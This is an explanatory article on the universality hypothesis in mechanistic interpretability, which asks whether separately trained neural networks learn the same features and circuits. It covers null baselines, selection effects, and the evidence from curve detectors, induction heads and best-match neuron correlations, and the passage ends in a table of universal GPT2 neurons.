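# Null baselines and selection effects in claims that neural networks learn the same features and circuits

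## What a universality claim says, and what it must be compared with

The universality hypothesis is that neural networks trained separately learn the same features and circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. If the hypothesis is true, a detailed account of one network also applies to others; otherwise, researchers have to start again with each new model. Finding similar-looking parts in two networks is not enough to test it, because almost any two networks that process the same inputs resemble each other to some degree, and some of the difference between them comes from the tools researchers use to look inside.

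### Neurons, features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. Every neuron has a numerical value, its activation, which depends on the input. A neuron in a vision model might have an activation of 8 on a photograph with a curved edge in the right place and 0 on a photograph of a blank wall. Activations also depend on the weights, the numbers attached to the connections between neurons. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights or the order of the data.

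Most language models are transformers, which process text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream after layer 5 is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of layers 1 to 5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this decomposition as central to this kind of analysis.

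A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". It need not have its own neuron. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A network can also represent a feature as a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of many neurons. Definitions vary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, while Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect how the model handles it. The definition affects claims of universality because two networks may each have a direction that tracks French text when only one of them uses it.

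A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector that uses window and wheel features from earlier layers to detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Because neurons mix features, researchers often analyse a layer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. In symbols, the SAE approximates an activation vector *a* as

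*a* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where *b* is a constant vector and most of the coefficients *h* are zero on any one input. Each pair (*hⱼ*, *dⱼ*) is a latent: *hⱼ* is its activation and *dⱼ* its decoder direction, the vector it adds when active. A latent is a product of the tool and may or may not correspond to a feature that the model uses. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that stays silent on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over the job.

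### The hypothesis and its strong and weak forms

The usual statement of universality comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of vision models. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They deliberately worded the claims strongly, following a list of three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

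They had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several vision architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also offered another explanation for earlier findings of highly correlated neurons in different networks. Different features, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies, will fire on many of the same photographs. They thought a proper demonstration would characterise several features, show that those features and not merely correlated ones recur in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

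They thought the answer would shape the research programme. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. Intermediate cases were also possible. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later pointed out that research on language models often assumes some universality implicitly, for instance that many transformers form attention heads that look back at the previous token.

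Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Their test case was group composition, a family of small mathematical tasks that includes addition modulo 113, where the numbers run round a circle as on a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning each number into a rotation. It picks a frequency *k*, represents *a* and *b* as rotations by 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113, and combines them into a single rotation for *a* + *b*. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by

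2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is largest exactly when *c* is the right answer. Any whole number *k* from 1 to 56 will do, and a network usually gains by adding up the scores from several frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this procedure is a special case of one that works for any finite group, with mathematical objects called irreducible representations in the place of frequencies.

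"A Toy Model of Universality" studied networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the general procedure every time, but the particular representations varied. In 50 further runs on the group of permutations of five objects, some representations turned up often, others less often and one never, and the number of representations per network also changed from run to run. The paper presents this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form. That conclusion depends on what counts as a feature. Every network learns the same feature if it is defined as "a representation of the group", but not if each representation counts as a separate feature.

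Barez and colleagues now draw the distinction slightly differently, defining weak universality as convergence of algorithms and strong universality as convergence of internal representations. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, and most of it comes from similarity scores that recent studies have shown to be fragile.

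### Four levels of sameness

Two forms are too few to sort the evidence. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels at which networks can be the same:

- Function: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, such as the same predictions of the next token.
- Algorithm: they reach those outputs by the same steps. Two networks trained to sort lists may or may not use the same sorting method.
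- Representation: their activations contain the same information, such as the position of each word in the text.
- Implementation: individual components do the same specialised job, as when each network has a neuron for French text.

Gurnee and colleagues add that sameness at any of these levels usually comes in degrees.

Two networks trained on modular addition can agree on the earlier items in the list but not the later ones. Suppose one network uses frequencies 4 and 31 and another uses 17 and 50. Both always answer correctly, so they agree in function, and both combine rotations, so they agree in algorithm, but their internal waves are different. A researcher who compared only their answers would call them identical, even though none of the first network's waves appear in the second.

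Two networks can also agree in representation but differ in implementation. For example, one network might have a neuron for each of two independent signals *x* and *y* of equal variance, while another has one neuron for (*x* + *y*)/√2 and one for (*x* − *y*)/√2. Both pairs carry the same information, because *x* and *y* can be recovered from either. But no neuron in one network has a full counterpart in the other, since every correlation across the two networks has a magnitude of about 0.71. Mixing thousands of signals in this way shrinks the correlations towards zero but preserves the information.

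Even for single components, "the same" has several meanings. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares latents by decoder direction, by the inputs on which they are active, and by how removing them changes the model's output. It proves that the first two measures can disagree completely even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, two latents may add the same vector but never be active together, because one is active only in English text and the other only in French. Two other latents may always be active together but add vectors at right angles. A report that latents "match" is therefore incomplete unless it states which measure was used.

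A universality claim also needs to state how the networks it covers can differ, whether in seed, size, architecture, training data or training method. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed. They assumed this was the smallest change, so the agreement they found would be a rough upper bound on the agreement to expect under larger changes.

### Null baselines, base rates and selection effects

A similarity score means little without a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure would give if the networks did not share the claimed features or circuits. This baseline can be high because most procedures search all the units in one network for the best match to each unit in another. If a researcher records activations on only 20 inputs and searches 10,000 candidates unrelated to the original neuron, the best correlation will typically be about 0.75, assuming independent, normally distributed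 activations. With a million inputs, it will typically be less than 0.01. Large samples remove these chance correlations, but they don't remove similarity that comes from the inputs themselves.

A base rate is the frequency of a property in the population the examples come from. If 30 per cent of the latents in each of two SAEs are active mainly on punctuation, and we pick one latent at random from each SAE, both will be active mainly on punctuation 9 per cent of the time. Base rates also affect numerical scores. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, describe each model by dimensions with no negative values. Any two such dimensions have some positive similarity even if they are unrelated, and this similarity is higher for dimensions that are active on many images. Without a correction, the dimensions active on the most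 images would tend to look the most universal.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by choosing which cases to examine or report in a way that is related to the result. Gurnee and colleagues classified only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons as universal, yet a figure showing the twenty best pairs would have made agreement look nearly total. Researchers can avoid this distortion by reporting the match rate, which is the share of all eligible units, displayed or not, that have a counterpart above a stated similarity threshold.

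In a well-known case of the same error from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where an uncorrected search over 300 film-review sentences found internal signals that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes this artefact, but a different baseline is needed when an effect is large compared with chance yet no larger than in a random network.

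### Four comparisons and the question each answers

Studies of universality use four main comparisons. Three are null baselines, and the fourth, which uses the same tool with a new random seed, is a ceiling that shows how high a score could have gone.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | Scrambles which inputs or units go together | Is there any relationship at all? | Whether shared inputs alone produce it |
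| Rotated basis | Swaps a layer's neurons for random mixtures of them | Do individual neurons matter? | Whether training gave the neurons their roles |
| Untrained weights | Repeats the analysis on networks with random weights | Does learning matter? | At which level the learned sameness lies |
| Reseeded tool | Applies the tool twice to one model, with different seeds | How much sameness could the method detect? | Whether the agreement exceeds chance |

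Shuffling gives a permutation null. If the researcher scrambles the order of the inputs for one network, its activations keep their overall distribution but no longer line up with the other network's. Almost any real connection between the networks will beat this null, even one that exists only because both saw the same bright and dark images. The researcher can also shuffle the matches between units. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports a test of whether an ablation, the removal of a latent's contribution, carries over between paired latents from separately trained SAEs. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in three settings, against none of 4,608 shuffled pairs. The matches clearly held information. But the shuffle left every trained SAE unchanged, so, as the paper notes, it could not isolate any effect of what the decoders had learned.

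The rotated-basis baseline addresses the gap between representation and implementation. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and searched the resulting mixtures for the best match to a given neuron. They then subtracted that correlation from the neuron's best correlation with a real neuron and called the difference excess correlation. A neuron with a large excess matches a single real neuron much better than it matches any of the random mixtures. The comparison makes most sense in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The residual stream has no such operation, so features there may lie along any direction.

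An untrained-network control keeps the architecture and inputs but removes the learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this full randomisation as one of several controls, along with re-randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network, and each control tests something different.

Researchers estimate the reseeding ceiling by training the tool again on the same model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this with several SAEs that differ only in seed, and counts how often each latent has a counterpart whose decoder direction matches its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents reappear. If two SAEs on one model agree on 40 per cent of their latents, a match rate of 35 per cent between two different models is close to the highest the method could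 have shown. If they agree on 95 per cent, the same 35 per cent would point to large differences between the models.

Beating one of these baselines doesn't mean beating the others. The two networks that mix *x* and *y* differently would easily beat a shuffle but do no better than a rotated basis. Two networks that start from identical random weights and hardly train would beat both, because their neurons would correspond almost perfectly, but the untrained versions would correspond just as well. A high ceiling also doesn't show that training produced anything, since two SAEs may find closely matching features in a network with random weights.

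Mahner and colleagues used several of these comparisons together. They reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions that summarise the similarities between its representations of 22,248 images. They then paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and scored each dimension by its average agreement with its partners. After correction against shuffled images, the scores ran from almost zero to 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on a single model gave a median ceiling of 0.84 for the agreement the method could detect, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64 per cent of that ceiling. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the floor. The scores depend on which models are compared. A rotated basis would have added nothing, because rotating a layer does not change the similarities between images. The result therefore concerns the information in the models,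 not their individual neurons.

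## Searching new models for features already known

One of the oldest ways to test universality is to study a feature closely in one network and then look for it in others. Vision models were a natural place to start because classifiers trained on photographs reliably develop edge detectors in their first layer. Olah and colleagues thought it would be unsurprising if later layers shared features too, and their examples are still among the best known.

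### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curved lines and edges at a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues studied a family of these neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. The neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and together cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that they detect curves. For example, adjusting an image's pixels to maximize a neuron's activation produced a curve. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the next neuron in the family became more active. They also worked out a method for detecting curves from the weights, and artificial neurons whose weights they set by hand to follow it behaved much like the originals.

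Olah and colleagues gave much weaker evidence from other networks. They displayed curve detectors from three more image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, beside those from InceptionV1, and left readers to compare them by eye. They wrote that curve detectors appear in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined", but did not say how many they had examined. Comparing pictures is a weak test because vision models also have neurons for circles, spirals and sharp corners, which they were careful not to count as curve detectors.

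A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of its field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, such as where a sharply focused object meets a blurred background. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found 15 of them in one layer of InceptionV1, then found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, and a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. In the four main networks, the detectors lay between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. Some of this agreement in depth may reflect where the researchers looked, because the paper does not list the layers searched.

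Schubert and colleagues also examined the weights, which makes the case for high-low frequency detectors stronger than the case for curve detectors. In InceptionV1, each high-low frequency detector draws on two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. The fine-texture group excites the detector on one side of its field of view and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse-texture group does the reverse. Schubert and colleagues summarised the detectors' incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 by their two strongest patterns, and again found one for fine textures and one for coarse. The method would have returned two patterns for any set of neurons, so the evidence is what the patterns respond to, not that there are two. A comparison with other neurons from the same layers would have shown how unusual this pair is.

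### Induction heads

In language models, researchers could score one case automatically, the induction head. An attention head is a transformer component that, for each token, divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue repeated text. If "Curie" followed "Marie" earlier in a document, at the next "Marie" the head attends to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to produce it.

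*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, defines induction heads by two behaviours on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the probability of that attended token (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot do well by exploiting patterns in ordinary language. The test for prefix matching repeats 25 random tokens four times and averages the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.

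The researchers applied these tests to 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the standard models with two or more layers, but never in those with one. The theory had predicted this, since one head must attach information about the previous token to each position before a head in a later layer can use it. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform both steps. The altered one-layer model showed the same sudden improvement in using earlier text that accompanies the formation of induction heads in deeper models.

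Two outside groups reported replications alongside the paper. Tom Lieberum applied the definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. Adam Scherlis and his colleagues at Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in small two-layer models. They replaced a head's attention with an idealised version of the induction rule and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. The simple rule recovered about 65 per cent, and also matching longer sequences raised this to about 75 per cent, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution outside the definition.

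These results describe what a head does but not the mechanism it uses. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of a token's previous copy and the induction head attends to the position after it. Researchers study such differences by comparing circuits.

The three searches also differ in how much they reported about cases that did not match:

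| Feature or component | Networks | How the researchers recognised a match | Units searched | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Four shown, others mentioned | By eye, from images | Not given | None mentioned |
| High-low frequency detectors | Six, including one with candidates only | By eye, with a check of the weights in three networks besides InceptionV1 | Not given outside InceptionV1 | None mentioned |
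| Induction heads | 34, plus outside replications | Numerical scores on random tokens | All heads scored, though some plots of large models emphasise 100, chosen with a bias towards high scores | One-layer models |

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest. In interpretability, this means searching for features that researchers can already recognise. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Curve Detectors* that they chose curve detectors because they are a small step from edge detectors, whose existence few people doubt, because artificial curves are easy to draw, and because the neurons lie close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection. These are good reasons to study curve detectors, but they also make curve detectors a poor guide to features in general.

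The same pressure affects which circuits get studied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) uses the term "Streetlight Interpretability" for the field's habit of choosing tasks that are simple to define and study, and notes that attempts on arbitrary circuits have been less successful. High-low frequency detectors are a partial exception. Nobody had predicted them, and researchers found them while systematically examining the early layers of InceptionV1, but they are easy to describe and to test with simple artificial images.

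This selection biases the result if recognisable features recur more often than the rest. Mahner and colleagues could check this because they had scored the universality of all 8,100 dimensions from their vision models before interpreting any of them. They grouped similar dimensions, picked 1,059 representatives, and showed people the 64 images with the highest values on each. The raters found no common object or visual property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. A researcher who had started from dimensions with an obvious meaning would have greatly overestimated how much the models share.

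The dimensions without an obvious meaning also mattered to the model's representation. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities between images. The loss was almost unrelated to the removed dimension's universality, with a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model. Some of the uninterpretable dimensions may be artifacts of the decomposition, which would make them hard to interpret and hard to find again. Even so, the study directly measures the bias that critics of hand-picked examples had suspected.

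### The missing denominator

To calculate a match rate, we need to know how many features the researcher searched for. Suppose a researcher studies one model and finds ten of its feature families in each of four other models. Her match rate is 83 per cent if she searched for 12 families, but only 1 per cent if she searched for 1,000. Readers can't tell which is true if the paper shows only the ten matches.

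She can say that most of the 12 families she searched for recur. Whether she can say that most families in the first model recur depends on how she picked the 12. If she drew them at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 52 to 98 per cent, so the claim would just hold. If she picked them because she knew what they looked like, that interval does not apply, and in a model with 1,000 families the true rate could be anything from 1 per cent, if none of the other 988 recur, to 99.8 per cent, if they all do.

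With 1,000 families, recurrence in all five models is rare, unless her search missed many genuine counterparts. The ten successes are also less certain. If a family with no real counterpart had an independent 30 per cent chance of a false match in each of the other four models, about 8 families in 1,000 would seem to recur everywhere by accident, compared with an expected 0.1 among 12 families. With a stricter test that had a 5 per cent chance of a false match, the expected number in 1,000 would be below 0.01, and she could trust the ten while still reporting that they are exceptional. The neuron search by Gurnee and colleagues resembles the case with 1,000 families, because it found only a small minority of neurons to be universal.

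Studies can also leave out the number of networks examined and the number of units searched in each. Finding a feature in four networks means something different if the researcher tried four or forty, and the null baseline depends on how many units were searched. The choice of unit also affects what counts as a failure. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to the network in which researchers had studied curve detectors most thoroughly. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, but others responded to curves at orientations for which no neuron existed. A search restricted to neurons would have recorded those orientations as missing.

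### What an existence claim needs

Olah and colleagues could fairly reply that they never claimed a rate, and that they left open whether features that recur across models are the exception or the rule. "Curve detectors occur in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50" is an existence claim, and a thousand failed searches for other features would not make it false. It needs a clear definition of a curve detector and a test strict enough to exclude lookalikes. It is also useful, because it gives researchers good reason to expect curve detectors in a new vision model.

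The second reply is that some detectors can run on every unit. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for the induction score. The model reads a list of *N* = 1,000 tokens twice in a row, and the score of a head is

*I* = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), summed over *i* = *N* + 1, …, 2*N* − 1,

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from the token at position *i* to the token at position *j*. The first copy of token *i* sits at position *i* − *N*, so the formula averages the attention that goes to the token just after it. A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score about 0.0007, which provides a rough null baseline.

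Recent studies have used scores of this kind to survey whole models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) covers all 208 heads of Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the highest induction score is 0.94. It ranks the heads by how far their behaviour departs from a prediction based on averages over a large body of text. The strongest induction head came third, and three more induction heads were in the top fifteen. This partly answers the streetlight objection, because the ranking criterion makes no reference to induction.

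*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classifies all 192 attention heads of a model with a newer attention design that compresses the information that heads read. It finds five induction heads (2.6 per cent), all in the same layer, whereas earlier work found them in several layers. The test used short children's stories instead of random tokens, so a head might have scored well for other reasons. Still, the count shows how little of a model a survey of induction heads describes, even when every model has them.

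Surveys can also show what strong induction heads have in common. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares induction scores with a number that measures how strongly a head's attention is tied to position. In each model, the ten heads with the highest induction scores were among the 7 to 30 per cent of heads with the lowest values. The correlation across heads, which ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, is more informative, because any ranking has a top ten whether or not its members are real induction heads. Many heads with low values are not induction heads, so the paper treats a low value as necessary but not sufficient for being one.

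The survey that best controls for differences between models covers a simpler component, the previous-token head. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how much attention every head gives to the previous token. The survey covered nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research, at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their location varied more than their timing, and in the smallest models they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

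Larger models also reached higher peak scores, but Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model, and the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher simply because the group is larger. He chose previous-token heads partly because he expected them to appear even in small models. He also notes that attention patterns alone do not establish what a head contributes to a model's predictions.

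A complete search supplies the missing denominator for one property at a time. It can establish that every model in a sample has an induction head, and what share of heads qualify, but it can't show whether the remaining heads have counterparts in other models. To conclude that most features recur, a researcher would need a list of features chosen without regard to which ones people already knew how to detect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns of "cherry-picked" achievements and finds that researchers have established universality only in toy models and for specific tasks.

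### Choosing features at random

Researchers can weaken the streetlight effect by sampling features before they know what the features represent. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes close to this for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The researchers trained SAEs on three such models. They drew 640 latents and neurons at random from each layer and rated their interpretability without knowing which were which. They also labelled 200 latents per layer across all three models, about 6,600 in total.

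The labels revealed curve detectors in the second layer of one model. In tests on curves at different angles, each of these latents responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. This is better evidence of recurrence than a gallery of similar images, and it extends the finding to a very different architecture. The survey also found latents nobody would have thought to look for, such as ones for the narrow space between two objects. Such latents were common in the middle layers, where raters found interpretation hardest. But the study compares its latents with those of older networks only by analogy, so it gives no match rate for the 6,600.

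Researchers who sample features at random must choose whether to study many briefly or a few in depth. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested this choice for a related quantity, the average interpretability of a model's units. People's judgments of 80 neurons from the vision model DINOv2 gave an average score of 0.556. Random subsets of 10 neurons gave averages close to this, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and subsets of 30 halved that spread. Reducing the number of neurons distorted the result less than reducing the number of images and judgments for each neuron. For match rates, a random sample of 100 features would give a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, provided the test for a match was reliable, and finding curve detectors in 100 more networks would not narrow that margin.

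## Matching single neurons by how they fire

A researcher can also search for counterparts without choosing any features in advance. She runs the same inputs through two networks and, for each neuron in the first, finds the neuron in the second with the most similar activations. This gives a match rate for the whole network, but the rate is hard to interpret. With many thousands of candidates, the closest match may fire similarly even if the two neurons represent different features.

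### How best-match correlation works

Networks with different seeds have no common order for their neurons. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network's outputs stay the same, so neuron 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another. For two language models, A and B, the search goes as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models.
2. Record every neuron's activation on every token. A million tokens give each neuron a list of a million numbers.
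3. Take one neuron from A and correlate its list with the list of every neuron in B.
4. Keep the highest of these correlations, which is the neuron's best-match correlation.
5. Repeat for every neuron in A, and count how many score above a chosen threshold.

The correlation between two lists *x* and *y* is

*r* = Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)(*yₜ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yₜ* − *ȳ*)²),

where *t* runs over the tokens and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so a neuron with activations between 0 and 2 can match one with activations between 0 and 200. Its square is the share of the variation in one neuron that a straight-line function of the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81 per cent of the variation, and a correlation of 0.5 for only 25 per cent.

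Several neurons in A may have the same best match in B. A one-to-one pairing instead uses each neuron in B only once and maximizes the total correlation.

### How similar the best of many looks by chance

We can treat each neuron's list of activations as a vector. After we subtract each list's average, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the same calculation works for correlations between activations and for cosines between directions inside a model. The number of dimensions, *d*, is roughly the number of inputs for activations and the width of the layer for directions.

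If a candidate points in a random direction in *d* dimensions, its cosine with a fixed target direction is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or 0.125 in 64 dimensions. If we draw the axes so that the target lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the candidate's unit vector. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1, and each square has the same average because the direction is random, so the squared cosine averages 1/*d*.

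When *d* is large, the cosine follows a nearly normal distribution, and the chance that it exceeds a value *c* is roughly e^(−*dc*²/2). Among *N* candidates, we expect about *N*e^(−*dc*²/2) to exceed *c*. The largest cosine lies near the value of *c* at which this number falls to one, which gives

largest cosine ≈ √(2 ln *N* / *d*).

| Candidates (*N*) | Dimensions (*d*) | Largest cosine by chance |
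|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 0.44 |
| 16,384 | 512 | 0.19 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.08 |

The chance level is less sensitive to the number of candidates than to the number of dimensions, because it depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm. In 512 dimensions, searching 131,072 candidates instead of 16,384 would raise the chance level only from 0.19 to 0.21.

The formula gives slightly high values. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive a finer approximation for the largest absolute correlation, with 2 ln *N* − ln ln *N* in place of 2 ln *N*. It lowers the three values to 0.41, 0.18 and 0.07. Both versions are inaccurate when there are very few inputs. In the earlier example of 10,000 candidates and 20 inputs, the simple formula gives 0.96, but the actual value is about 0.75.

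The common practice of displaying the best pair in the whole collection raises the chance level further, because the search covers all pairs rather than the candidates for one neuron. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the closest two of *N* random directions have a cosine near √(4 ln *N* / *d*) when *d* is large enough. For 16,384 directions in 512 dimensions that is about 0.28, so a gallery of the best pairs needs a higher baseline than a typical neuron does.

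The other is to match a neuron with a combination of several candidates. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (Fan, Han and Liu, 2013) simulated 60 observations of 6,400 independent variables, and the best combination of four was often almost indistinguishable from the target variable.

The formula also assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, which real activations are not. A few strong signals often account for much of the variation in a layer, so the vectors crowd into a small part of the space and have larger cosines. If 16,384 directions lay in the same 50 of 512 dimensions but were otherwise random, the largest cosine would be about 0.62 instead of 0.19. The formula therefore usually gives too low a chance level for a real network. Shuffling real activations avoids the assumption that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, but it removes any similarity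 that comes from showing both networks the same inputs.

### An early search in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers with nearly the same design as AlexNet, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracy ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers recorded each network's activations on the same images and compared neurons in corresponding layers. A neuron here means a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

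In each of the five layers they examined, the best-match correlations ran from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The match rate between the first two networks, with a threshold of 0.5, depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer | Neurons | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core set of features and that each also learns some the others lack. This result did not seem to depend on using correlation to match neurons. When they repeated the search with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

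For most neurons with high scores, best-match and one-to-one pairing gave the same partner. Where the two methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They found a group like this in the second layer, where four neurons in one network and three in the other responded to green objects.

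A neuron without a single counterpart may still correspond to a small group. To test this, the researchers predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They needed an average of about 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second to predict almost as well as with the full set. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers said they did not fully understand why. So, at least in the early layers, some of the missing matches reflect a difference in implementation more than in representation.

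The study reports no null baseline. Chance alone would produce only small correlations. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and even if each counted as a single observation, the best of 384 unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of only about 0.015. The main worry is that both networks saw the same photographs, which can produce some correlation on its own. Without a baseline that keeps the shared images, a best match of 0.3 could be a weak counterpart or none, and the threshold of 0.5 has no clear meaning.

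### Universal neurons in GPT2

Gurnee and colleagues extended this kind of search to language models and added a stronger baseline. They used replications of OpenAI's GPT2 in two sizes, training five models of each size from different random seeds, and repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M. The neurons are in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. GPT2-medium has 24 such layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in all.

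They ran 100 million tokens through the models in passages of 512 tokens, leaving out line breaks and the markers for padding and the start of a text. They computed the correlation between every neuron in the first model and every neuron in the four others, across all layers. Each pair of GPT2-medium models has almost 10 billion pairs of neurons. Storing the activations of two models would have taken about 39 terabytes at two bytes per number, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those at the end.

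For the baseline, they used the rotated basis described earlier. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is

*Eᵢ* = (1/4) Σ [max *r*(*i*, *j*) − max *r*(*i*, *j*′)],

summed over the four other models. Here *j* runs over the real neurons of the other model, and *j*′ over the random mixtures. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models average 0.79, and the best random mixtures average 0.30. Its excess is 0.49, just below the threshold. A neuron with a lower raw correlation can still count as universal. If its best matches average 0.60 and its baseline is 0.05, its excess is 0.55, which is above the threshold.

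| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

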